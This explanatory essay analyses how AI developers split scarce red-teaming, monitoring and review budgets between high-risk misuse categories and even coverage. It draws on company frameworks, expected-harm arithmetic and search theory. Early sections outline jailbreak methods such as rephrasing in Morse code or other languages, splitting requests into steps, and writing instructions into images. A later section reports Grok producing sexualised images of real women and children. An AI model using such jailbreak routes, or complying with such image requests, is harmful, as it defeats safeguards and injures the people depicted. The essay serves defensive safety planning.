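# Dividing a limited budget for red-teaming and monitoring AI misuse: concentration on high-risk categories or even coverage

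## Red-teaming, monitoring and the budget to be divided

Companies that build large AI models try to keep people from using them for harm, such as planning a biological attack, breaking into computer networks, running frauds or making sexual images of someone without consent. They attack their own systems to find weak points, watch how people use the systems after release, and block some requests outright. This work takes skilled people, computing power and the patience of ordinary users. No developer has enough of these to cover every kind of misuse thoroughly, so each must decide how to divide what it has. One option is to give most of it to the few kinds of misuse that could kill thousands of people. Another is to spread it evenly, since nobody knows for certain where the next serious misuse will come from. Auditors, police forces and software testers have long faced the same choice, and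 much of the theory comes from those fields.

### Attacking, watching and blocking

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system, before or after its release, to find ways of making it cause harm. The practice comes from computer security, where a company pays people to break into its own network. A red-teamer might ask a model for help with a crime, get a refusal, and try again in Morse code, in Swahili, or in a series of innocent-looking steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists all three methods. A method that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain.

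A model's weak point can be an ordinary feature such as image input. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft test of a model that reads both text and images. The model usually refused harmful instructions in the text box but often complied when testers wrote them across a picture.

The practitioner's essay *Red-teaming* distinguishes whether the safeguards trigger from what the model can do once they fail. If a model agrees to explain how to make sarin, the tester still has to find out whether its knowledge of the chemistry is accurate.

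Red-teaming also differs from benchmarking, in which evaluators ask many models a fixed set of questions and compare the scores. Red-teamers adapt to the system they are testing, so they can find kinds of harm that nobody had thought to write questions about, but this takes far more human work.

Monitoring means examining real use of a deployed system to detect misuse. Much of it relies on classifiers, which are models or small programs that label a request, an answer or a whole conversation as harmful or harmless. People then read some of what the classifiers flag. Some monitoring happens later, on stored records. For example, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would keep traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that a user spreads over many requests.

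A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, including trained refusals, blocking classifiers, limits on access and account bans. A classifier can be both a monitor and a safeguard. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a classifier detected requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and sent them to an older, less capable model to answer.

### What is scarce

Expert hours are the most obvious limit. Language models can judge whether an answer contains hate speech, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found them less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, where only specialists can tell whether an answer would help an attacker. These specialists are few and can't replace one another. A virologist, for example, can't do much to test for invoice fraud. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports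 that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards in the month before launch. The added staff came from other teams, which left fewer people for other work.

Automated attacks need fewer people, but each attempt uses up a model query. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester must repeat an attack to learn how often it works. In one Microsoft test for gender bias, the team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

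Computing power limits monitoring at scale. OpenAI uses a reasoning model to check content against written safety policies, and in some launches this kind of safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The company cannot easily run the model on everything, so it uses smaller classifiers to select the content the model checks.

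Human reviewers are even scarcer. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a marketing firm's compilation, puts ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. A reviewer who reads one message every ten seconds for eight hours reads 2,880, so reading everything would take roughly 870,000 reviewers working every day.

The last budget is users' limited tolerance for wrongly refused requests. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful (the base rate) and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations (the false-positive rate). In a million conversations, it flags 9,999 harmless ones and at most 100 harmful ones, so even a fairly accurate check mostly affects innocent people.

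Developers use this tolerance knowingly. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch, but far more often for biologists, because Anthropic had blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update two months later cut fallbacks to a less capable model on biology queries by about 85% in testing, though queries on virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also warns that extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

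A developer cannot freely convert one of these budgets into another. More computing power does not make up for a shortage of toxicologists, and a larger review team does not increase the friction users will tolerate. The best split may therefore differ by resource. For example, a developer can sensibly concentrate its expert hours on high-risk categories while running an inexpensive classifier over everything.

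### Why nobody can test everything

Public red-teaming has become very large, but it is still small compared with ordinary use of ChatGPT. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. By early December 2026 it had counted 8.5 million conversations, from 19 challenges and 147 models. In the November 2026 challenge alone, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models in twelve days, and 157,308 of those attempts (2.8%) succeeded. On the Superlines figure, ChatGPT handles 5.7 million messages in a little over three minutes. CTV News reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's products had more than a billion active users.

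Each variable added to a test plan multiplies the number of queries. Testing 1,000 harmful tasks with 30 known jailbreak techniques in 50 languages, 20 times each, takes 30 million queries for one version of one model, and that covers only single messages. Real attackers also hold long conversations, combine techniques and invent new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point to a theoretical result that, for any output a language model has some chance of producing, however small, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. No finite list of tests can rule out every such prompt, and a new model version makes many of the old results doubtful.

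### Ways of dividing the effort

A category of misuse is a group of harmful uses that a developer treats together when it allocates effort, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or fraud. Suppose a team has 100 hours to divide among five categories. Concentrated coverage gives most of the hours to the categories the team ranks as riskiest, though ranking them is hard. The team might give 80 hours to biological weapons and 5 to each of the others. Even coverage gives each category 20 hours. Minimum coverage guarantees a share to every category, or to randomly chosen cases, regardless of the ranking. If each category is guaranteed 10 hours, the team can allocate the other 50 as it likes. If it gives them all to biological weapons, the split is 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10.

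Under randomised coverage, the team chooses what to examine at random, using probabilities that are set in advance and need not be equal. For example, it could draw a category every morning and give biological weapons a 60% chance. This yields the same average split, but an outsider cannot predict which category the team will examine on a given day.

Even coverage still requires choosing what gets an equal share. In an example with invented figures, a service has 20,000 conversations a week on topics close to misuse, from 10,000 users who each raise only one topic. Its reviewers can read 600 of those conversations.

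| | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the week | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Users | 500 | 1,500 | 8,000 |
| Reviews if equal per category | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Reviews if equal per conversation | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Reviews if equal per user | 30 | 90 | 480 |

A manager could honestly call any of the three allocations even, although they give biological weapons 200, 60 and 30 reviews. Spending equal effort on each user shifts attention away from people who hold many conversations, which may be a mistake if persistent attackers are among them.

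Gaps of this size occur in practice. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on OpenAI's mental health update, about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed signs of problems such as psychosis or mania. A random sample of 100,000 weekly users would include about 70 who showed such signs, while a random sample of 100,000 messages would include about 10 that did.

Giving every category equal effort also has a weakness, because the allocation depends on how the categories are drawn. OpenAI's safety framework puts biological and chemical capabilities under one heading, whereas Gray Swan lists chemical and biological risks separately. If a team gave every heading the same hours, listing the two separately would double their combined hours relative to fraud, even though the danger was the same.

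### Finding failures, measuring them and preventing harm

The best allocation also depends on the purpose of the reviews. In the example of 600 reviews split equally by category, suppose reviewers find that the model gave harmful help in 20 of the biology conversations, 4 of the cyber conversations and 2 of the fraud conversations. If the aim is to find serious failures, the next reviews should lean heavily towards biology, where reviewers found ten failures per hundred conversations, compared with one per hundred in fraud. For this purpose, the team needs examples of failures that engineers can fix, preferably bad ones, and doesn't need a representative picture of the whole service.

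Estimating how common failures are requires correcting for uneven sampling. The reviewers found 26 failures in 600 conversations, or 4.3%, but this overstates the rate for the whole service because they read one biology conversation in ten and only one fraud conversation in fifty. Scaling each category up to its full size gives about 200 failures in biology, 160 in cyber and 100 in fraud, for a total of 460 in 20,000 conversations, or 2.3%. This correction works because the reviewers drew conversations at random within each category and knew each one's chance of being picked. Attacks that a red-teamer picks by hand have no such known chance, so they can't be corrected in the same way.

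OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates on one set of tests, which OpenAI built around cases its existing models had handled poorly, are "not representative of average production traffic". Gray Swan's 2.8% needs the same care, since it comes from people competing to break models rather than from ordinary customers.

The difference matters most when testers find nothing. If 3,000 randomly drawn conversations contain no failure, the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Anthropic's outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. That is evidence that one is hard to find, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Bengio and colleagues stress that failing to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources.

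Reducing or deterring harm is a separate goal, and progress towards it depends on what the effort changes. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and separate product teams have to develop the fixes. Finding a failure that nobody fixes adds to knowledge but doesn't prevent harm. The useful measure here is the marginal return, which is the reduction in harm from the next unit of effort. It can be small even in a category with many failures if those failures are trivial or very hard to fix.

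Deterrence works by raising the attacker's costs. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the goal of practical security as making an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the rest slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. A check that catches few people may still be effective if it deters many others from trying.

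Much of the dispute over concentration comes from confusing these aims. A critic may object that a team that tested its model only for help with biological weapons cannot say how often the model helps fraudsters. This is true, but it doesn't follow that moving hours to fraud would prevent more harm. A defender of concentration may reply that biological attacks are worse than frauds, which matters for prevention but is little help in predicting where testers will find the most failures.

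### The case on each side

The argument for concentration starts from expected harm, which is the probability of each harmful event multiplied by its severity, summed over the events in a category. A disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year and would cost 10 billion dollars has an expected harm of 10 million dollars, as much as 10,000 frauds of 1,000 dollars each. If a few categories hold most of the expected harm, and effort can reduce it, most of the effort should go to them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends that red teams target the highest-risk vulnerabilities because testing is expensive and the range of possible attacks is very broad. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes modeling attacks step by step so that defenders can put scarce resources at the bottlenecks. Difficult attacks may also take weeks of expert work to find,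 so a team that divides its time among all categories might find none of them. Anthropic said it blocked so much harmless biology because misuse there could be catastrophic.

The argument for even coverage starts from doubt about how the categories are ranked by risk. There is no long record of AI-assisted disasters from which to calculate probabilities, and a category can look safe because no one has examined it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that weaknesses often appear differently across demographic groups and settings, so testers need many perspectives as well as many prompts. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers' safety frameworks cover only some kinds of risk and give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. Attackers may also be adaptive, meaning that they learn where the defence is weak and target those areas. Strong protection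 in one category can then cause displacement, in which attackers move to a less defended category or system. As a result, the residual harm, which is the harm that remains despite the defence, may fall by less than the developer expected. The first hours of testing in a neglected category may also be more useful than further hours in a heavily tested one, because the easy weaknesses are still there to find.

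## What makes a category of misuse high-risk

A developer that wants to concentrate its effort has to rank the categories first, and "high-risk" can mean either likely or severe. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives expected harm, a single number for each category. The likelihood of AI misuse depends on how many people could carry out an attack and how much the model helps them. Some developers also consider whether anyone could repair the damage.

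### The parts of the ranking

Severity is the damage from one event. Developers usually measure it in deaths or dollars, which suit epidemics and ransomware better than the harm to a teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her. A category can therefore rank low just because its harm is hard to count.

The likelihood of misuse depends heavily on how many people are capable of it. Suppose 500 people in the world know how to make a certain weapon, and one person in a million would want to use it. The chance that any of the 500 would want to is about 1 in 2,000. If a model gives the same ability to 50 million people, about 50 of them would want to use the weapon, at the same rate of malice. The calculation assumes that skill and malice are unrelated, which may be wrong, since laboratories vet their staff and few people would train for ten years in order to kill. Still, it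 helps explain why developers worry so much about models helping novices.

The extra help a model gives over other tools is often called uplift. Suppose fraudsters would steal 10 billion dollars a year without a particular model, and the model raises this by 1%, or 100 million dollars. Suppose also that biological attacks have an expected harm of 20 million dollars a year without the model, and the model raises this sixfold to 120 million, which also adds 100 million dollars. The total harm from fraud is still about 84 times larger, but most of it would happen without the model, and the developer's safeguards can do little about that part.

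A model's uplift depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for its most dangerous capabilities, uses the tools available in 2021. If a developer instead compared its new model with rival models already on sale, it might find almost no uplift in any category, and every developer could excuse itself by pointing to the others. The framework allows OpenAI to relax a safeguard if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival.

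Reversibility is the last part. A bank can sometimes refund a stolen payment, and a company can restore its files from a backup, but nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread. Damage that people can repair is less severe in the end, so a ranking that scores both reversibility and severity may count the same fact twice.

### Equal expected harm and a tenfold error

A rare catastrophe can have the same expected harm as a smaller but common harm. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic costing 10 trillion dollars, and also helps with 50,000 frauds a year that cost their victims 2,000 dollars each. Both categories have an expected harm of 100 million dollars a year.

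The tie disappears if the estimate of the pandemic's probability is wrong by a factor of ten:

| Yearly chance of the pandemic | Expected harm, pandemic | Expected harm, fraud | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $100 million | Pandemic, by ten to one |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $100 million | Tie |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $100 million | Fraud, by ten to one |

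The developer is unlikely to learn from experience which row is right. If the true chance of a pandemic is 1 in 10,000 a year, ten years will pass without one 99.9% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000, that rises to 99.999%. Ten years without a pandemic are therefore almost no evidence for one estimate over the other. The fraud figure may also be wrong, but investigators can count cases and correct it.

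Errors of this size are easy to make. An analyst who cannot observe a catastrophe usually estimates its probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. If there are four steps and the analyst overestimates each by a factor of 1.8, the product is more than ten times too high, even though none of the four estimates would look unreasonable.

### What companies and lawmakers single out

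OpenAI gives the most explicit test for choosing categories. It closely tracks a capability if five criteria are met: there is a plausible path to severe harm, evaluators can measure the capability, the harm would be severe, it would be new compared with what existing tools allow, and it would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Two misuse categories met these criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattack. The third tracked category, AI that speeds up AI research, is mostly about losing control of the technology.

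Four of the five criteria correspond to parts of risk described above. The exception is measurability, because a danger is no smaller when evaluators have no good test for it. This matters for nuclear weapons, which OpenAI moved from its tracked list to a research list partly because nobody can fully study them outside classified settings and partly because of physical barriers such as access to fissile material. Only the physical barriers lower the risk. OpenAI also said that nuclear weapons are probably of substantially greater severity and that it would prioritise research on them. It dropped persuasion, meaning the use of a model to manipulate people's views, because it did not fit the definition of severe harm.

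Persuasion returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with new laws. The framework's other three categories are cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; and loss of control. Its threshold is also much lower, at more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may suit it better than testing before release. That is a reason to spend few red-teaming hours on manipulation, but not to monitor it lightly.

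Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, two of them about chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that could significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree make potentially catastrophic weapons. The other covers models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The remaining two concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. Cyberattack has no threshold of its own, yet Anthropic doubled its cyber safeguards staff before launching Fable 5, so the thresholds don't reliably show where it spends its money. Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on social effects deal with other harms it considers important.

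Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 2026), sets misuse levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. In the previous version, Google DeepMind explained that it looks for "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. Google DeepMind (2025) described the framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. Taken literally, this approach leaves out likelihood, so a merely conceivable disaster would outrank a probable accident. OpenAI also prioritizes biological evaluations over chemical ones because the potential harm is more severe.

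The law now supports much the same list. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, names CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control as systemic risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, includes a similar publication requirement.

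| Policy or law | Misuse categories singled out | Bar for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, from one incident |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Potential for catastrophic damage |
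| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation | Severe harm by a foreseeable path |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Systemic risk |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators built on categories the companies had chosen, and the companies now write compliance documents around those categories. If the first list missed something, the later ones probably missed it too.

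A threshold that applies to single incidents also excludes, by definition, categories whose harm is spread across many small incidents. If a model helped swindlers cheat 2 million people out of 1,000 dollars each, the victims would lose 2 billion dollars in total, but no single incident would come near a threshold of 1 billion dollars.

### How well companies explain their choices

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%.

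The results on setting priorities were poor. Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four areas of risk, and most do not explain why they chose those over others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining exclusions. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither explains why the excluded risks do not meet them. Cohere, a Canadian developer, does explain that it leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and AI systems that copy themselves because it considers the studies of them too immature. Immature studies make the size of a risk uncertain, but Cohere treats them as grounds for setting the risk aside.

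No company published the probability or severity scores behind its priorities, so outsiders cannot check whether biological weapons rank first because someone estimated their expected harm or because everyone assumed they should. All twelve companies also scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Without a stated limit, it is hard to tell when a category has received enough effort and the next hour should go to another.

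These scores measure written commitments, so they may miss careful analysis that a company doesn't publish, or give credit for promises it ignores. The assessors also have some ties to the work and methods they judged. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, and three of the six assessors helped write *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which recommends the kind of numerical estimates that the companies lost marks for omitting. The central finding doesn't depend on the assessors' preferences, though, because whether a company has published a probability can be checked directly.

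The assessment is partly out of date because it covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says its new Risk Reports quantify risk across all its deployed models, and the current policy requires each report to include the criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess. OpenAI says in its newer framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, but the framework describes capability levels in words, without probabilities.

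### Following an attack step by step

Quantitative risk models are meant to fill this gap. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* breaks a category into scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. For each scenario, analysts estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at every step of the attack, and the damage if it succeeds. They do this first for a world with little or no use of AI, then estimate how a model with given test scores would change each number.

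Most of the numbers come from experts, because there is little data on harm from AI. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws a value from each range and multiplies them together, repeating this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses. The result might be a statement such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed 1 billion dollars a year". A regulator can compare this with a limit, as aviation authorities do when they require certain failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

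An invented example shows how such a model could guide defence. Without AI, 50 criminal groups each attempt 10 ransomware attacks a year. To succeed, they must get into a network (80% chance), move through it unnoticed (10%) and get the victim to pay (50%). That makes 20 successful attacks a year, costing 2 million dollars each, or 40 million in total. Once an AI model is available, the number of groups doubles to 100, and the chances rise to 90% for getting in and 30% for moving unnoticed. There are now 135 successful attacks a year, costing 270 million dollars.

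Suppose a developer has time to build only one safeguard against a cyberattack. Stopping the model from helping attackers break in would reduce the loss by $30 million, because breaking in was already easy, while stopping it from helping them move unnoticed would reduce the loss by $180 million. Both steps belong to the same category of misuse, so the developer could give "cyberattack" a large share of the budget and still spend most of it on the wrong step.

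The *Methodology* also recommends using the model to decide what to test. Suppose experts put the chance of getting in between 85% and 95%, which gives a total loss of 255 to 285 million dollars, and the chance of moving unnoticed between 10% and 60%, which gives a loss of 90 to 540 million. An hour of red-teaming is more useful on the second question, because the answer could change the decision. By this reasoning, a team should direct some of its testing towards the categories it is least certain about, which may not be the ones with the highest estimated harm.

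The *Methodology* is weakest in its inputs. It was developed mainly on cyberattack, where criminals supply a steady stream of cases, and it acknowledges that scarce data makes risk models hard to check against reality. Numbers do make errors easier to find. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and the yearly figures barely move, someone can check which estimate was wrong. That isn't possible for an attack that nobody has yet carried out. The method also does not claim to cover diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption, so it may be least useful for some of the categories that the frameworks already leave out.

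### Harms that are already happening

Critics of the catastrophe-first ranking object that it neglects people whom AI misuse is hurting now. Their argument has four premises:

1. People already use AI to commit fraud, make sexual images of real people without consent, produce child abuse material and carry out unlawful surveillance.
2. The total harm is large.
3. Effort spent on catastrophes reduces the effort available for these categories.
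4. Moving some of that effort would prevent more harm than it would allow.

The Grok scandal is strong evidence for the first two. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of the social network X can ask it to edit pictures there. Around the New Year of 2026, large numbers of users told it to undress women in ordinary photographs or put them in bikinis, and it often did, posting the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's images that it had made about 3 million sexualised pictures in eleven days, or roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

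How bad that is compared with a small chance of a pandemic depends on how much harm one assigns to each picture. At an invented figure of 1,000 dollars per picture, the harm over the eleven days comes to 3 billion dollars, three times OpenAI's threshold for a systemic risk. But the harm would fall outside OpenAI's definition at almost any value per picture, because humiliation is not damage to property and 3 million pictures of different people are hardly one incident.

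The case gives much less support to the claim that catastrophe work crowds out everything else. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI the second-highest score for describing concrete threat scenarios, at 31%, but the lowest of the twelve companies for measures to treat the risks, at 5%. xAI had therefore promised little protection against catastrophes either, at least on paper. A company that neglects most risks is not evidence of what happens when a careful company concentrates its resources. Crowding out is more plausible for engineers, computing power and users' patience, which a developer can move between categories, than for specialists such as virologists.

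Whether moving effort would prevent more harm depends on the category. In mid-January 2026, X announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. If a company can introduce a restriction within weeks of a scandal, a modest effort beforehand would probably have prevented a great deal of harm. Reuters reporters still obtained such pictures in later tests, but the first hours of work were worthwhile. Fraud is harder to prevent because a swindler's email can look just like an ordinary business letter. Refusing to write it annoys many honest customers, and the swindler can write it without help. The objection is convincing for sexual images and child abuse material, where a request often shows its purpose, and weaker for fraud. Surveillance lies somewhere between them, because the same search for a person's address may come from a stalker or an old friend.

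The European Commission reported in December 2026 that an EU ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material had begun to apply. The ban does not depend on 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage. EU law now prohibits this kind of image abuse separately from its list of systemic risks, where priorities depend on expected catastrophe and image abuse would never have been included.

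### Irreversibility and heavy tails

Defenders of concentration reply that present harms can be corrected after they appear. X changed Grok after the scandal, and the EU changed its law. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and other dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents, and that an irreversible or global harm could remove the chance to learn this way. A developer that acts on image abuse only after the first disaster allows a few weeks of harm, but the first engineered epidemic may cause most of the harm that category will ever cause, so effort there has to come early.

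Irreversibility is a good reason to prepare for catastrophes before they occur, but smaller harms can be irreversible too. A woman whose fake nude has spread across the internet cannot get it back. Her case fits OpenAI's criterion of immediate or irremediable harm quite well, but the severity threshold excludes it. An epidemic differs in scale, because a whole society might be unable to recover from it.

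The other reply concerns heavy tails. A distribution of losses has a heavy tail when very large events, though rare, account for much of the total. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year that cost about 1 million dollars each, for a total of 1 billion. How much should one expect to lose to attacks costing a trillion dollars? It depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they get bigger:

| Each tenfold increase in cost makes attacks | Trillion-dollar attacks | Expected loss from them each year |
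|---|---|---|
| 5 times rarer | One in 16 years | $64 billion |
| 10 times rarer | One in 1,000 years | $1 billion |
| 20 times rarer | One in 64,000 years | $16 million |

In the first row, the largest attacks matter 64 times as much as all the million-dollar ones combined. Past incidents usually include no trillion-dollar attack, even when such attacks account for most of the expected harm, so a developer that allocated effort only by reported misuse would badly underrate the category.

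The critics can answer that the table undermines the reply too. The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 4,000. Investigators can count million-dollar and ten-million-dollar attacks to see which row fits, but they must then assume that the pattern continues through five more tenfold increases, up to a size of attack that nobody has observed. The pattern could easily break, because there might be few targets worth a trillion dollars, or the largest attacks might need a team that is bound to be noticed. For biological weapons, there are few cases even of small attacks. The *Methodology* notes that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the danger without AI, but that limit is little guide to the danger when novices have expert help.

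Existing data can't settle this disagreement. The tail argument justifies substantial spending on catastrophes despite a clean record, since we would expect a clean record so far whether the risk is high or low. But it doesn't establish whether their share of the budget should be 50% or 90%, and anyone who defends a very lopsided split is relying on a probability that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Splitting effort among known harms is simpler and depends on marginal returns.

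### Categories that never reach the list

A ranking can also fail because nobody thought of a category. In *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack worries that the threats people call high priority may be the ones that came to mind first. Teams may also stop looking once they have found a few alarming threats or their budget for fixes seems full, and may never return to the threats they set aside. His example is academic research on the security of language models, much of which dealt with model theft. Theft is a priority for the companies that own the models, but perhaps less important than a model that helps someone plan a mass shooting.

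Shostack advises teams to separate two questions they tend to mix, what can go wrong and what to do about it. A team should first work through its system methodically, for example by drawing how data moves through it and checking each part against a standard list of threat types, and only then set priorities. He also suggests testing the ranking by checking whether different people rank the same threats alike and whether one person gives the same ranking a few months later. Checking the ranking against events is harder, because the team's defenses may be the reason a threat didn't appear.

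He gives no measurements to support this practitioner's warning, but Stelling and colleagues found something similar in the company frameworks. All twelve scored between 0% and 10% on looking for previously unidentified kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 mention that red-teaming may turn up new risks, and Nvidia says it may test for emerging ones, but none describes a process for finding them. Nor does any company commit to using red-teaming results to update its account of how harm happens, so an unexpected risk found in testing may never change the priorities.

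Benchmarks have had the same weakness. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) observed in *AIR-Bench 2024* that earlier safety tests took their categories from previous papers, intuition or common sense, and that these matched poorly with the risks named in regulations and company policies. They drew 314 detailed categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, then wrote 5,694 test prompts, or about 18 per category, which is close to even coverage. Eighteen prompts can reveal that a model freely helps with something nobody had checked, but they are far too few to show that a determined attacker would fail. The categories are also limited to what some legislator or company had already thought to prohibit.

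In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to widen its monitoring of models inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that this monitoring had focused on the uses it considered highest-risk and had not covered every training run or use of a model with tools. OpenAI extended the monitoring after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that its Astra model might be extremely capable at cyberattack. For models above a certain capability, it now requires monitoring of all training by trial and error and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it monitors every use with tools. In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack, the highest in its framework. OpenAI still gives the most attention to its most capable model,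 but it no longer trusts its risk ranking enough to leave so much lower-ranked activity unmonitored.

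## How marginal returns decide the split when attackers do not react

Suppose a team has estimated the expected harm in each category and must decide how many weeks of work to give each one. If attackers do not react to the defence, this is an old optimisation problem. The US Navy worked on it during the Second World War, when it had to divide its search effort among areas of ocean that might contain a submarine. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) traces the theory of optimal search to that work. The chance that the submarine is in an area corresponds to the expected harm in a category.

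Write H for the expected harm in a category, x for the weeks spent on it, and s(x) for the share of the harm that survives x weeks of work. The team wants to make the total residual harm as small as possible:

H₁s₁(x₁) + H₂s₂(x₂) + … + Hₙsₙ(xₙ), where x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ equals the budget.

A category's marginal return is the harm that one more week of effort there would remove. If one category has a higher marginal return than another, the team should move a week to it from the other. Such moves stop helping when every category that receives effort has the same marginal return. A category gets nothing if even its first week would remove less harm than this shared return. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023), an earlier paper by Hong, describes the same rule for searches, where every location receives effort until its rate of return falls to a common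 threshold.

The rule depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each additional week spent on a category achieves less than the week before. Otherwise, a team could keep moving weeks between categories until no small move helps and still miss a much better split.

### Four categories and forty weeks

Suppose the team has 40 weeks to divide among four categories, A, B, C and D, with expected harms of 100, 20, 5 and 1 million dollars a year. In each category, the share of harm that remains after x weeks of work is exp(−x/10), so about seven weeks of work halve the remaining harm.

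With this curve, the marginal return is a tenth of the harm remaining in the category, so the best plan is to work on whichever category has the most harm left. The team starts with A, which takes 16.1 weeks to bring down from 100 million to 20 million dollars. A and B are then level, and the team divides its time equally between them. After 40 weeks, each has 6.05 million dollars of harm left. C started lower than that, at 5 million, so it gets no work, and neither does D.

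| Policy | Weeks on A, B, C, D | Harm left ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Even coverage | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 46.4 |
| Everything on A | 40, 0, 0, 0 | 27.8 |
| In proportion to harm | 31.7, 6.3, 1.6, 0.3 | 20.0 |
| Best split | 28.0, 12.0, 0, 0 | 18.1 |

Neither even coverage nor putting every week on A removes the most harm. Even coverage puts ten weeks on D, which removes 0.6 million dollars of harm, while adding those weeks to A would remove another 23 million. If all forty weeks go to A, the last one removes only 0.2 million dollars, while a first week on B would remove 1.9 million.

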